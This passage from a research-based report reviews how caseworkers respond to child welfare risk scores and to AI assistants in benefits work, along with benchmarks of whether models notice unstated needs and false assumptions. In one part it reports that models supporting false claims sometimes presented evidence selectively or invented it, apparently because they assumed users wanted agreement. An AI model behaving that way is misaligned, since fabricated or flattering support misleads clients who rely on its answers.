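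Bias and rationing depend on more than the individual worker. Barnes and Henly (2015), in *They Are Underpaid and Understaffed*, cite research by Watkins-Hayes (2009) and others that traces caseworkers' decisions to their resources, working conditions and conflicting policy goals.

Barnes and Henly analysed 85 interviews with people who received childcare subsidies in New York and Illinois. Clients typically had bad experiences applying for and renewing the subsidy, and almost all complained that the process was cumbersome. Their opinions of the workers varied more. Some described poor treatment but blamed it on overwork, tight budgets or the workers' lack of power. In earlier research by Soss (2000), which Barnes and Henly cite, clients described applications as demeaning and caseworkers as callous.

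Other parents saw the subsidy as a privilege, and some accepted poor treatment as something aid recipients should expect or even deserve. One said, "any help is better than none, so I hate to complain". If an agency asked this parent how satisfied they were, the answer might be favourable. The agency would learn more by asking how many calls the parent had to make, whether anyone explained the decision and whether the childcare payments had stopped.

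### When child welfare workers reject a risk score

Caseworkers often defend their discretion by saying that they know the context, but researchers rarely hear them use that knowledge to overrule a statistical prediction. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decided which ones to investigate.

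The county had recently introduced a tool that scored a child's risk of being removed from home within two years, from 1 to 20. It used 460 pieces of data about past contact with child welfare services and public benefits, but nothing from the new report. At the time, a score below 9 meant a risk of less than 5 percent, and a score of 20 meant a risk of 35 percent. The county chose at random which teams would see the scores. Those teams reviewed the family's history and the report, made an initial decision, and were then supposed to take the score into account.

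Workers accepted scores that matched their own judgment, and the researchers found no case of anyone questioning a score that supported the team's decision. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated workers because they still had to choose whether to investigate. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number".

When a score differed from the workers' judgment, they usually said it was wrong because the tool lacked context and gave too much weight to old events or to particular risks such as drinking. High scores changed only two decisions, both from not investigating to taking further action. In one, a score of 16 led a worker to reconsider cuts that might have come from scratching but that nobody had been able to explain with confidence. In the other, a score of 20 prompted the team to contact the colleagues already reviewing an earlier report about a child in an alleged sexual abuse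 case.

Across the referrals, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and the decisions to investigate. This is surprising even if the teams ignored the scores, because people who judge danger well should often agree with a tool that predicts it well. But the teams had to decide whether a particular report justified an investigation now, while the tool predicted removal over two years. For example, a family with a high score could be the subject of a trivial new report, and a child could be injured in a family with no history.

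Social workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also disagreed with a similar tool's scores about a third of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University research reported by AP. The research also found that the tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation. Overruling a score might therefore correct an injustice, but it might also introduce one, because caseworkers differ widely in how they judge the same risks. According to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, caseworkers' biases can also enter the tools.

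### When is context evidence?

Context is good evidence when it is a specific fact that bears on the decision and the tool didn't have. One Douglas County team wanted to investigate because a child had been injured in an altercation with the mother. The injury was in the new report, so the score couldn't reflect it. The team was right to give it more weight than a prediction from old records.

Sometimes a fact justifies overruling a score even if the score is correct. In four cases, teams decided not to investigate because the family already had a social worker or the parents had already been referred to a counsellor for substance abuse. The children might still have been at high risk, but state rules let workers deal with new concerns as part of an assessment that was already open, so another investigation might have added little.

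Other explanations were weaker. One team decided not to investigate a report of neglect with a score of 19. A worker argued that the score was inflated because the child got soap, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually got home from school. These details might make the new report less alarming, but they aren't a reason to think the tool had overestimated the risk from the family's history. Workers also guessed that some scores were high "because of the alcohol", although they didn't know how the tool weighted its data. Some admitted that they hadn't read the training materials.

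The clearest sign that the teams were rationalising is that they criticised only the scores they disagreed with. If the tool misses recent events, it will sometimes give a low score to a child who has just become unsafe. A team that took this flaw seriously would worry about low scores even when it had already decided not to investigate. Marianne's caseworkers made a similar mistake with her IQ score.

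The transcripts don't include what later happened to the children, so we can't tell whether the teams made bad decisions, or whether the workers were right more often than the scores. To find out, a county could have teams record the facts behind each override, then follow the cases and check which kinds of reasons proved correct.

The county could also change when teams see the score. Seeing it last keeps it from influencing their first impression, but by then they have a decision to defend. If they see it first, they might notice only the facts that fit it. As a compromise, teams could write down what they know and what they are unsure about, look at the score, and only then decide.

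## What happens when AI assistants are used in benefits work?

The child welfare teams in Douglas County usually dismissed a risk score that didn't match their own view. An AI assistant may be more persuasive than a bare number, because it answers in sentences and gives reasons. Whether that persuasiveness helps clients depends partly on how well caseworkers can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

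### A test of SNAP rules with 125 caseworkers

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who averaged about four years' experience. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules and was asked not to look anything up. The questions were meant to be hard because they covered mistakes that eligibility workers often make. The caseworkers thought only about half of the questions reflected situations they met day to day.

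A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer to each one, which the researchers had generated in advance with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The suggestions appeared gradually on the screen, as if a chatbot were typing them. For each question, the researchers and their SNAP experts picked the most helpful correct suggestion and, if the models had produced any wrong ones, the most plausible of those. By mixing correct and wrong suggestions, they could set the chatbot's accuracy for each caseworker anywhere from 53 to 100 percent, so the results also provide some evidence about better chatbots.

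| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' own accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The chatbot's suggestions helped caseworkers on average, even when many of them were wrong. But once the chatbot was about 80 percent accurate, caseworkers gained less from further improvements, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers got 22 percent right by themselves and 65 percent with a chatbot that was always correct, although they would have got 100 percent by copying its answers.

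The researchers think the caseworkers didn't trust the chatbot enough. That is probably part of the explanation, but the caseworkers also had no good way to decide when to trust it. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, with no significant difference between good and bad chatbots. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better. Telling everyone to trust the chatbot more would raise their scores if it were excellent, but they would also accept more of its mistakes.

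Quoting the relevant policy beside each suggested answer might help, because caseworkers could then check the answer against it. The researchers are studying whether it does. But checking takes time, and the suggestions saved almost no time. Caseworkers typically took 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, even though they didn't have to type a prompt.

### When does a wrong suggestion do most harm?

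For 35 questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion while others saw a correct one or none, so the researchers could compare the effects directly. I added the last column of the table below using their figures.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
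| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The break-even figure is the share of a chatbot's suggestions that must be correct for its gains and losses to balance. On easy questions, a correct suggestion added 10.4 percentage points to caseworkers' accuracy and a wrong one took away 45.3. If *p* is the break-even share, then 10.4*p* = 45.3(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.81. A chatbot that is right three times out of four would therefore make caseworkers worse at questions they already answer well. It would help them a great deal on hard questions, because they have little accuracy to lose there.

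These thresholds are rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy, and the experts had chosen wrong suggestions that sounded convincing. Gosciak and colleagues put the loss on easy questions at about two-thirds. Still, an office that judges a chatbot only by its average effect could miss new mistakes in its most routine work.

### Every question came ready-made

Each question came with a card listing five facts about the client, such as age and disability status. One question asked whether the client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer was yes for a client aged 60 or over and no for a younger adult without a disability.

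The 67-year-old at the food pantry needed the same rule, but she had asked how to appeal, so a navigator had to think of the deduction unprompted. In the trial, the question already mentioned the deduction and the card gave the client's age. The scores therefore measure how well caseworkers knew and applied the rules, not whether they would have noticed that a client was asking the wrong question, with or without a chatbot.

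A chatbot that Nava had built for caseworkers in Los Angeles did worse on slightly more realistic questions. The researchers gave it 89 of the questions in two forms. It got 85 percent right when it could choose from a list of answers, but 76 percent when it had to write its own. They attribute the drop partly to the ambiguity of open questions, which led to answers with irrelevant details. Questions from real clients are often even more ambiguous.

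### Fourteen weeks with a working chatbot

Nava also tried its chatbot in real casework. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. The chatbot was part of a website the caseworkers already used to check clients' eligibility. It drew its answers from sources Nava had vetted, and it linked to those sources.

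About 65 percent of the caseworkers who had access to the AI assistant used it. They entered an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use declined over time. The assistant was more popular at sites that handled clients quickly than at those that worked with them for months. Caseworkers at the slower sites may have fewer rules to look up, or may spend more of their time on problems that no rule can settle.

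Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) explains why some people didn't use the chatbot. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others felt they already knew the answer or preferred official websites. They also worried about outdated rules and wanted to see when each answer was last updated. The chatbot had no information about nearby shelters, hotlines or agencies, so it couldn't provide much of the local information that clients need.

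The AI assistant did fill some gaps. One navigator used it to learn about tax credits for foster youth before holding advice sessions, but the navigator first had to think to ask about foster youth.

We can't tell from the pilot whether clients received more benefits. Judging by caseworkers' survey answers, the chatbot may have made their work less of a strain, but too few completed the final survey to be sure. Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves accuracy by 40 percent, but that figure comes from the trial with prewritten suggestions, where caseworkers didn't have to remember to use the chatbot or work out what to ask it.

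Code for America and the AI company Anthropic have a similar pilot, the SNAP Policy Navigator, which uses Anthropic's Claude to answer caseworkers' questions about specific cases. Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* describes the project's aims but gives no results.

### Drafting follow-up questions in Colorado

Colorado's unemployment agency tried AI on a task that depends more on noticing relevant details. When someone has quit a job, an eligibility worker called an adjudicator has to decide whether the reason entitles them to benefits. A claimant may mention unsafe conditions only in passing, and the adjudicator has to notice that this could matter and ask about it. Many adjudicators keep their own spreadsheets of questions to copy and adapt.

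For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a tool with two language models. The first read the claim and the employer's response and suggested topics to pursue. The adjudicator chose among these or added others, then the second model drafted questions that the adjudicator could edit. The researchers trained the models on past cases handled by some of the agency's most experienced staff.

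Eight adjudicators tested the tool on 200 old claims, using it one week and not the next. Six members of the agency's quality team then compared the questionnaires without knowing how each was produced. The tool made little difference. With it, adjudicators finished an average of four seconds sooner, which could easily be chance, and asked an average of 4.3 questions instead of 3.8. The reviewers had no clear preference for the questionnaires written with its help. Yet all eight adjudicators rated it useful, and half thought it saved time.

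The tool looked much better when compared with the agency's past work. In 54 percent of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires staff had originally sent, and in 31 percent they preferred the originals. This result is uncertain because there were only 90 comparisons. But reviewers also preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56 percent to 26 percent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

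Magesh and colleagues suggest three reasons why the adjudicators did so well unaided. They may have been better than average, since the agency chose them for the trial. They had no backlog and could see all the relevant information in one place. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study. If the agency had compared the tool only with its past work, it would have credited AI with an improvement that its own staff could make in better conditions.

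Most adjudicators don't work in those conditions, however. The researchers think the tool would probably help during a backlog, when an agency has hired many inexperienced people, which is plausible but untested. Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with it. Without it, their work had been weaker than their colleagues'. We can't conclude much from two people, but a list of topics should help most when someone would otherwise have missed them.

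The adjudicators also improved the AI's drafts. They sent only 22 percent unchanged, and reviewers preferred the edited versions. In Los Angeles, by contrast, caseworkers with good chatbots did worse than the chatbots alone. The task may explain the difference. An adjudicator who has read the claim can judge whether a question is worth asking, but a caseworker who doesn't know a SNAP rule can't tell whether a chatbot's confident statement of it is correct.

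The trial used old claims, so nobody answered the new questions. It therefore couldn't show whether those questions would have brought out important facts or just given claimants more to fill in.

### Following a family through its case notes

Caseworkers also need to notice when a case has changed direction. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a Canadian child welfare agency that was concerned about keeping some families in its system too long. Each family normally has a service plan of activities to complete, such as learning to control anger. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could track progress on these activities in caseworkers' notes.

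The researchers used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that could run on local computers, which kept the records confidential. They asked it whether each of 6,031 notes from 100 cases showed work on an activity in the plan. One of them labelled the same notes by hand and consulted colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

The model agreed with the researcher on 80 percent of notes in cases that lasted up to 145 days, and on 73 percent in cases of 233 to 387 days. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, fell from 0.60 in the short cases to 0.40 in the long ones, and was 0.47 in the longest cases of all. The main problem was that the model marked irrelevant notes as relevant. It did this with 27 percent of irrelevant notes in the short cases and 47 percent in the long ones.

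Many of the errors came from specialist terms or missing information. "Safety plan" has a specific meaning in child welfare, but the model tended to count any mention of safety as one. The researchers had removed people's names, so the model couldn't tell which parent had done something, though a human reader often could from context. It also missed a note about mental health care because it didn't understand a hospital's acronym or the term "Form 1". A larger model with fuller records would probably avoid many of these mistakes.

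Other cases were hard for people to label too. One plan called for a mediator to settle a custody dispute, but the parents' conflict left the caseworker reluctantly arranging visits between them. Managers might say this didn't count as progress because mediation wasn't the caseworker's job. Front-line staff might say it did, because such help builds trust with a family. Even a better model can't label such a case correctly if the agency hasn't decided what counts as progress.

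The model was more promising at tracing themes. It tagged notes by subject, such as mental health, custody or conflict. In the longest cases, health and legal problems that weren't in the plan became more common over time. For example, a plan for a parent to spend more time with a child might become useless when that parent is under house arrest. A supervisor who saw this pattern could ask whether the plan needed to change.

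But the researchers only spot-checked the theme labels. They also relied on their own labels to separate notes about the plan from other notes, the step the model had difficulty with. An agency would need to solve that problem before using the themes as an automatic warning.

The Canadian and Colorado researchers both used small Llama models, with eight billion parameters, because the records had to stay on secure systems. Their results are weak evidence about what the best models can do, but they show that confidentiality can determine which model a caseworker gets.

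### Chatbots that clients use themselves

A client who uses a chatbot alone has no caseworker to correct a misunderstanding. New York's health department has a virtual assistant called Wanda for the nutrition program WIC. Nearly half of its users thought they were starting an application, according to Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits*.

It is easy to see why people think they have applied for WIC after using Wanda. According to Hunger Solutions New York's *Connect Families to WIC with Wanda*, Wanda asks whether people are pregnant, how old their children are and whether their income is within the limits. An application would ask for similar information. A mother who answers these questions may wait for a decision that will never come. A navigator would probably discover the mistake as soon as the mother asked when she would hear back.

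Code for America and the state tried adding live chat with human agents. People wanted confirmation and action, but the agents, like the chatbot, couldn't see the systems that local WIC agencies used, so they often had to refer people elsewhere. The state decided to improve Wanda and the website instead.

America.gov, which the US government launched on September 29, 2026, covers far more programs. According to Oberoi's *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (2026), people can type or speak a question or upload a PDF, and the site answers from more than 29,000 official sources on subjects such as benefits, deadlines and eligibility. The site could help clients who don't understand a letter, like those in Burton's study who struggled to read theirs out to a telephone adviser.

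At launch the site could only provide information. *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that the government plans to add forms, applications and renewals from 2027, and that the president has ordered agencies to integrate many of their services with the site. That may not be enough for SNAP, because states run the program. The site would still have to connect to the 67-year-old's state system before she could use it to report her medical costs. In the Pennsylvania trial, much of the benefit came from helpers who completed applications and followed up on them, which an information service can't do.

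There is little evidence yet about the quality of America.gov's benefits advice. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked the chatbot 37 questions about subjects such as autism and vaccines and found that it got some right and some wrong. Benefits questions draw on different sources, so its accuracy on them could be higher or lower. A good test of its benefits advice would also include clients who ask about the wrong thing.

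### What do clients trust a chatbot with?

Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people whose SNAP applications had been rejected at least once. Each tried a chatbot based on GPT-4o and Indiana's policy manual. Several expected to ask it questions more freely than they would ask a person. One said, "you can ask questions all day long and it's not gonna care".

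Someone might ask a chatbot a question they'd be too embarrassed to ask a caseworker, but withhold the details it needs to answer. One participant wouldn't give the chatbot a case number, despite regularly sending such information to caseworkers through channels that may not have been secure.

Some participants feared that AI would interpret the rules more strictly than a person. One wanted a human to conduct the interview. When he had no lease to prove his housing costs, a caseworker had suggested another kind of proof. Another participant thought a chatbot could give similar help by pointing out deductible expenses. A third hoped AI would be more neutral, after a caseworker had allegedly recorded a false income of tens of thousands of dollars, but still preferred to get information from caseworkers because of their experience.

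Half of the participants accepted the chatbot's answers without wanting to check them, even though the researchers had stressed that it could be wrong. This is worrying, since trained caseworkers in Los Angeles couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. But the sample was small, the researchers recruited on Reddit, and nine of the ten participants had a bachelor's or professional degree. People with less education or less experience with technology might trust a chatbot more, or might not use it at all.

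Trust also depends on who runs the chatbot. One participant preferred a university or local food bank to the government, while another looked for a government web address. America.gov may therefore reassure some clients and put off others.

### When the caseworker takes the blame

Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, held online workshops with 16 peer specialists from a New Jersey organisation and ten of the people it serves. Peer specialists have lived through mental illness or addiction and help others with recovery and with practical problems such as housing and benefits. The researchers used comic strips to explain a proposed AI system that would recommend services, so participants were describing their expectations of the system, not their experience of using it.

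The peer specialists warned that clients often hold back facts about their income or criminal record. Peer specialists try to interpret what people leave unsaid, but an AI assistant could take an incomplete story literally and recommend something the client can't get. Peer specialists also know when advice is useless, whereas an assistant might suggest a service in another town with no bus connection, or recommend eight hours' sleep to someone who doesn't know where they will spend the night.

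They did see advantages. An assistant could bring together information about housing, health and money, and a peer specialist and client could learn to use it side by side. But one peer specialist said a ridiculous answer would "a hundred percent lessen the trust" between specialist and client. The client might blame the person who had introduced the tool.

Caseworkers may also avoid relying fully on accurate chatbots because following a bad suggestion could end a relationship that took months to build. The Los Angeles trial didn't carry that risk, since a bad suggestion there could lead only to a wrong answer. More accurate tools would reduce the risk, but caseworkers would still need to know when to check an answer.

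The peer specialists wanted to hear the client's story before using AI, and some would have used it only between meetings. They also wanted clients to be free to refuse it. One specialist begins a first meeting by asking, "What would an ideal day look like for you?" The specialist often learns from the answer what the client cares about and what is standing in the way, and can then ask the assistant a better question.

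## Do AI assistants notice unstated needs and wrong assumptions?

A client who has just applied for SNAP might tell an AI assistant, "Thanks, that's sent." A navigator would warn her to expect an interview, because missing it could end the claim, but an assistant might leave out this crucial warning and only wish her luck. Researchers have started to measure how often models notice unstated needs and wrong assumptions, but their tests cover subjects like travel plans, cancer and child welfare data, not conversations with benefits clients.

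### Picking up on a passing remark

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 models would act on needs that users implied but did not state. Early in a conversation, the model had to infer a need from one detail. In the middle, it had to combine several details. After the user signalled that the task was done, it had to add something useful based on an earlier detail.

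In one early test, a user asked what belongs in a design review package for a small streetscape and mentioned that the coordinator was away that week. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B passed by warning that the coordinator's absence could delay the project. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got partial credit because it suggested a log of unresolved items but mostly supplied the checklist the user had asked for. In a test near the end of another conversation, a user had finished the paperwork for an art installation and was about to load the car. GPT-5.5 passed with a packing list drawn from earlier details. Qwen3.5-397B failed with a reply that praised the plan and offered more help.

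Language models generated the conversations. One of them, the planner, had access to the user's hidden goal and revealed at most one main clue per message. Before the assistant replied, the planner also set the criteria for a pass, partial credit or a fail, so that the judge could not later treat any impressive remark as the intended answer. A general offer of further help always failed. Another model wrote the user's messages in one of 24 styles, some terse, some chatty and some hostile. The assistant had access only to the conversation.

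The researchers ran the conversations once with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant and kept 198 of them, with 624 scored moments. Each of the 16 models then wrote new replies at those moments only, so all of them faced the same histories and criteria. These are the pass rates for six of the models:

| Model | From one detail | From several details | After the task is done |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
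| GPT-5.5 | 68.7% | 75.4% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4% | 64.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 18.5% | 8.9% |

Qwen3.5-397B scored highest on inference from one detail, at 72.9 percent, and a much smaller Qwen model scored almost as high. GPT-4o did far worse. Several of the benefits studies described earlier used GPT-4o, so they may understate what newer models would notice. But on the tests after the task was done, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 37.2 percent, and 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20 percent.

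### Why do models stop when the user does?

Harfi and colleagues think these results reflect a difference in policy, meaning a model's learned way of choosing what to do, as well as in ability. The end-of-task criteria were more lenient than the others, since any useful next step would pass if it was based on something the user had mentioned. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the low scores either, because for 15 of the 16 models, the pass rate didn't fall as the relevant detail got further back in the conversation.

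When models failed at the end of a task, it was mostly because they didn't try to add anything new. Of the 1,079 such failures that the researchers classified across eight models, 44 percent were generic closings and 45 percent repeated work the model had already delivered. Only 4 percent were suggestions with no basis in the conversation.

General ability also predicted end-of-task scores poorly. Kimi K2.6 roughly matched GPT-5.5 on some coding and mathematics tests but passed only a fifth as many end-of-task tests. Across the 16 models, end-of-task scores had an average correlation of 0.51 with six standard benchmarks, while those benchmarks correlated with each other at about 0.83. The gap is partly due to most models scoring so low on the end-of-task tests that there was little variation to predict.

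GPT-5.5 led with both easy and difficult communication styles, which the researchers take as further evidence of a consistent policy. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria and judged the replies, and it may have favoured a model from the same family. On a smaller sample, GPT-5.5 led the second-best model by 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as judge, but by 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. End-of-task moments were the hardest for every model under all three judges, so that finding is more reliable than the size of GPT-5.5's lead.

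The researchers tested whether people dislike unrequested advice, which might be another reason a model holds back. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the criteria for each end-of-task moment and had it write a new reply. Human raters preferred the new reply to the model's ordinary one in 80 percent of the 144 comparisons that weren't ties, and usually preferred it even when the ordinary reply had already passed.

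The preference study weakens the argument that politeness is a good reason for models not to raise unstated needs. But Gemini was given criteria that described what kind of contribution to make, so the study doesn't show that it would have found that contribution without them. A general instruction to suggest a next step would have been a fairer test. The raters were also reading other people's conversations, and someone who got extra advice at the end of every chat might soon tire of it.

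### Helping without interrupting

An assistant that always offered a next step would do well on end-of-task tests but could be exhausting to use. *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether models could also recognise when to stay silent. The test used transcripts of 100 sessions of real speech, with 3,936 turns, from people who had consented. At each turn, the model could offer help or say nothing. The researchers had labelled 41.9 percent of the turns as needing help.

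| Model | Gave suitable help when needed | Stayed silent when not needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.5% | 88.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 88.9% |
| IntentFlow (Qwen3-30B after training) | 83.1% | 85.2% |

Many models were good at staying silent but missed most of the turns where someone needed help. Xie and colleagues tested each model with three instructions, one encouraging help, one discouraging it and one doing neither, and reported the best result, so changing the instruction wasn't enough to fix the problem. Training was much more effective. IntentFlow, their own model, gave suitable help nearly three times as often as the model they built it from and was only slightly worse at staying silent. However, the same team built the training data and the test, which may have favored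 IntentFlow, and most of the models it was compared with were small and fast.

Models also got worse as conversations went on. Gemini 3 Flash spoke up unnecessarily more often. When nobody needed help, it stayed silent 96 percent of the time in the first four turns, but only 73 percent in turns 57 to 60. GPT-5 Mini became too quiet instead, giving suitable help on 80 percent of the early turns that needed it but only 51 percent of the late ones. This would matter in benefits advice, where important facts can emerge late. Some of Burton's clients, for example, raised serious matters just as a call was ending.

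### Finding facts the user hasn't given

A passing remark can give a model a clue, but sometimes the missing fact isn't in the conversation. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated town. A user might ask, "Where is Lin Wei?" because they want to know whether she is free to talk. The model could see where she was, but had to use a lookup tool to find out whether she was busy.

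The researchers scored answers to 100 such questions from 0 to 1, according to how well they covered the hidden need. The model averaged 0.22 without tools, 0.73 with them, and 0.80 when it also started by inferring what the user might really want. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the missing facts. The inference step helped most with questions like the one about Lin Wei, whose wording gave no hint of the need. In other tests, it didn't help when the model already had the hidden facts or when no tool could reach them.

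Human raters found the answers written with the inference step less factually accurate than those of the ordinary tool-using version. The answers were also nearly twice as long, and Li and colleagues think the model was adding claims that its lookups didn't support. All the main tests used GPT-4o mini, so a newer model might make fewer of these errors. But an assistant could still correctly guess that a client needs help with medical costs and then give her false information about them.

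An assistant connected to the agency's records could see that the 67-year-old has no medical deduction, but it would learn that she spends $235 a month on her health only by asking her. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested whether open-weight models would ask about a user's hidden goals in artificial planning tasks. None of the models asked anything until they were told to, which isn't surprising because the first prompts told them to state the user's goals directly. When a second prompt had them ask questions, with another model answering for the user, they identified the goals much better in some types of task.

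### Questions built on a false belief

A client's question may also contain a false presupposition, which is an untrue assumption built into the question. For example, a client might ask, "How do I apply without my sister, since everyone at one address has to apply together?" An assistant that accepts the assumption might help the client look for a new address instead of explaining the household rule.

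Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models with roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests. The first was a neutral question, the next two expressed increasing belief in the claim, and the last two asked for an article supporting it. The final request also demanded evidence. They compared reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with versions that did little or no reasoning.

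Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percent. The reasoning models still failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of false claims, and 37 to 70 percent when the user demanded evidence-based writing. These figures include answers that took no position as well as those that agreed. The researchers tested models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro in December 2025, so current models may do better.

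Sathyanathan and colleagues then read 240 cases in which two of the models had supported a false claim. The model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning in 57 percent of the cases, and had presented evidence selectively or misrepresented it in 43 percent. It had invented evidence in about 12 percent, almost always when the user had asked for an article. The researchers suspect that models assume the user wants agreement.

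The strongest requests may make the problem look worse than it is, since someone who asks for a one-sided article may know it is one-sided. But benefits clients do need persuasive documents. If the 67-year-old asks for a letter arguing that the agency miscalculated her award, an assistant might write a convincing one without checking whether she reported her medical costs.

#### What happens when models challenge too much?

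Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that having an assistant check every assumption before it answers can make its answers worse overall. They tested several ways of catching false assumptions, including special instructions, extra training and checking each assumption separately. The methods that worked best on questions with false assumptions tended to do worst on questions without them.

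Models were weakest at fact-checking, where they tended to reject any assumption they couldn't confirm, including true ones. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96 percent of the false assumptions but accepted only 31 percent of the true ones. It did better on simple questions based on an encyclopedic database, rejecting 94 percent of the false assumptions and accepting 76 percent of the true ones.

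False assumptions are also less common in ordinary use than in most tests. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found false assumptions in about 13 of them. Suppose an assistant checked 100 cancer questions with one assumption each, and 13 of the assumptions were false. At Gemini 3 Flash's rates, it would correctly reject 12 or 13 false assumptions and wrongly reject about 60 true ones. When the researchers weighted their results by this 13 percent rate, simply answering the question was the best method they tested.

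They note that the share of false assumptions may be higher in medicine and law, where people know less about the subject. The same is probably true of benefits. But even if half of the assumptions were false, the same fact-checker would correctly reject 48 false assumptions and wrongly reject about 35 true ones.

A navigator who doubts a client's assumption can ask about it instead of accepting or rejecting it. If a client says that the agency stopped her SNAP because of her sister's wages, the navigator can ask what reason the notice gives. A web search can confirm the rule on whose income counts, but only the notice or the case file can show what the agency did. An assistant should therefore look up doubtful rules and ask about doubtful facts in the client's account. If the client turns out to be right, a well-chosen question also does less damage than a correction.

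### Predicting the wrong thing in child welfare

AI assistants can also misread requests from professionals. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) asked 11 models to write code to predict which children reported to a child welfare hotline would be reported again within six months. The agency would use the predictions to decide which new reports to investigate.

An investigation can change whether a child is reported again. In the invented records that the researchers used, families the agency investigated also received services such as counselling and home visits. On average, 30 percent of children would be reported again without an investigation and 10 percent with one. If the agency had investigated nearly every family of a certain kind, a model trained on all the records might rate such families as low-risk. A worker who relied on that rating might then stop investigating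 families like those the services had helped.

The agency needs to know the risk if it does nothing. If *X* is what the records contain about a case and *Y*(0) is what would happen without an investigation, the target is the expected value of *Y*(0) given *X*. A model trained on every recorded outcome, *Y*, instead predicts *Y* given *X*, which mixes outcomes for families that got help with outcomes for families that didn't.

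Zhang and Coston call code "target-aligned" if it uses a suitable method to estimate what would happen if the agency didn't investigate. The simplest method is to train only on cases the agency didn't investigate. A second method also uses only these cases, but gives more weight to those that resemble cases the agency usually investigated. A third trains on all cases, with the agency's decision as an input, then predicts every outcome as if the agency had decided not to investigate.

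These methods work only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if the agency sometimes did not investigate similar cases. If workers often investigated because of something they heard on the call but didn't record, even target-aligned code could be wrong.

Five of the models were new in September 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Each answered the basic request 30 times, and 34 of the 150 answers (23 percent) contained target-aligned code, compared with none from the six older models. Opus 5.5 gave 24 of those 34 answers. When the researchers added a short description of the setting, all 150 answers from the new models were target-aligned.

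#### Why did a few sentences matter so much?

The new models already had most of the information, because the basic request stated that the predictions would inform screening decisions and that families under investigation received services. In 57 percent of their answers to this request, the models described the problem but didn't fix it. GPT-6 Astra described it in 28 of its 30 answers and fixed it in none.

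The basic request was to predict the column for new reports, and most of the models did that. The extra description explained that the agency wanted to investigate high-risk cases and that "screening may have protective effects". It also said that the models could learn from past decisions, but that the finished tool couldn't use the decision as an input because nobody would have made it yet. These details made the purpose clearer, but they also came close to naming the problem and hinted at a solution. The perfect score therefore shows that the new models had the technical skill, but not that they would notice the problem in a vaguer request.

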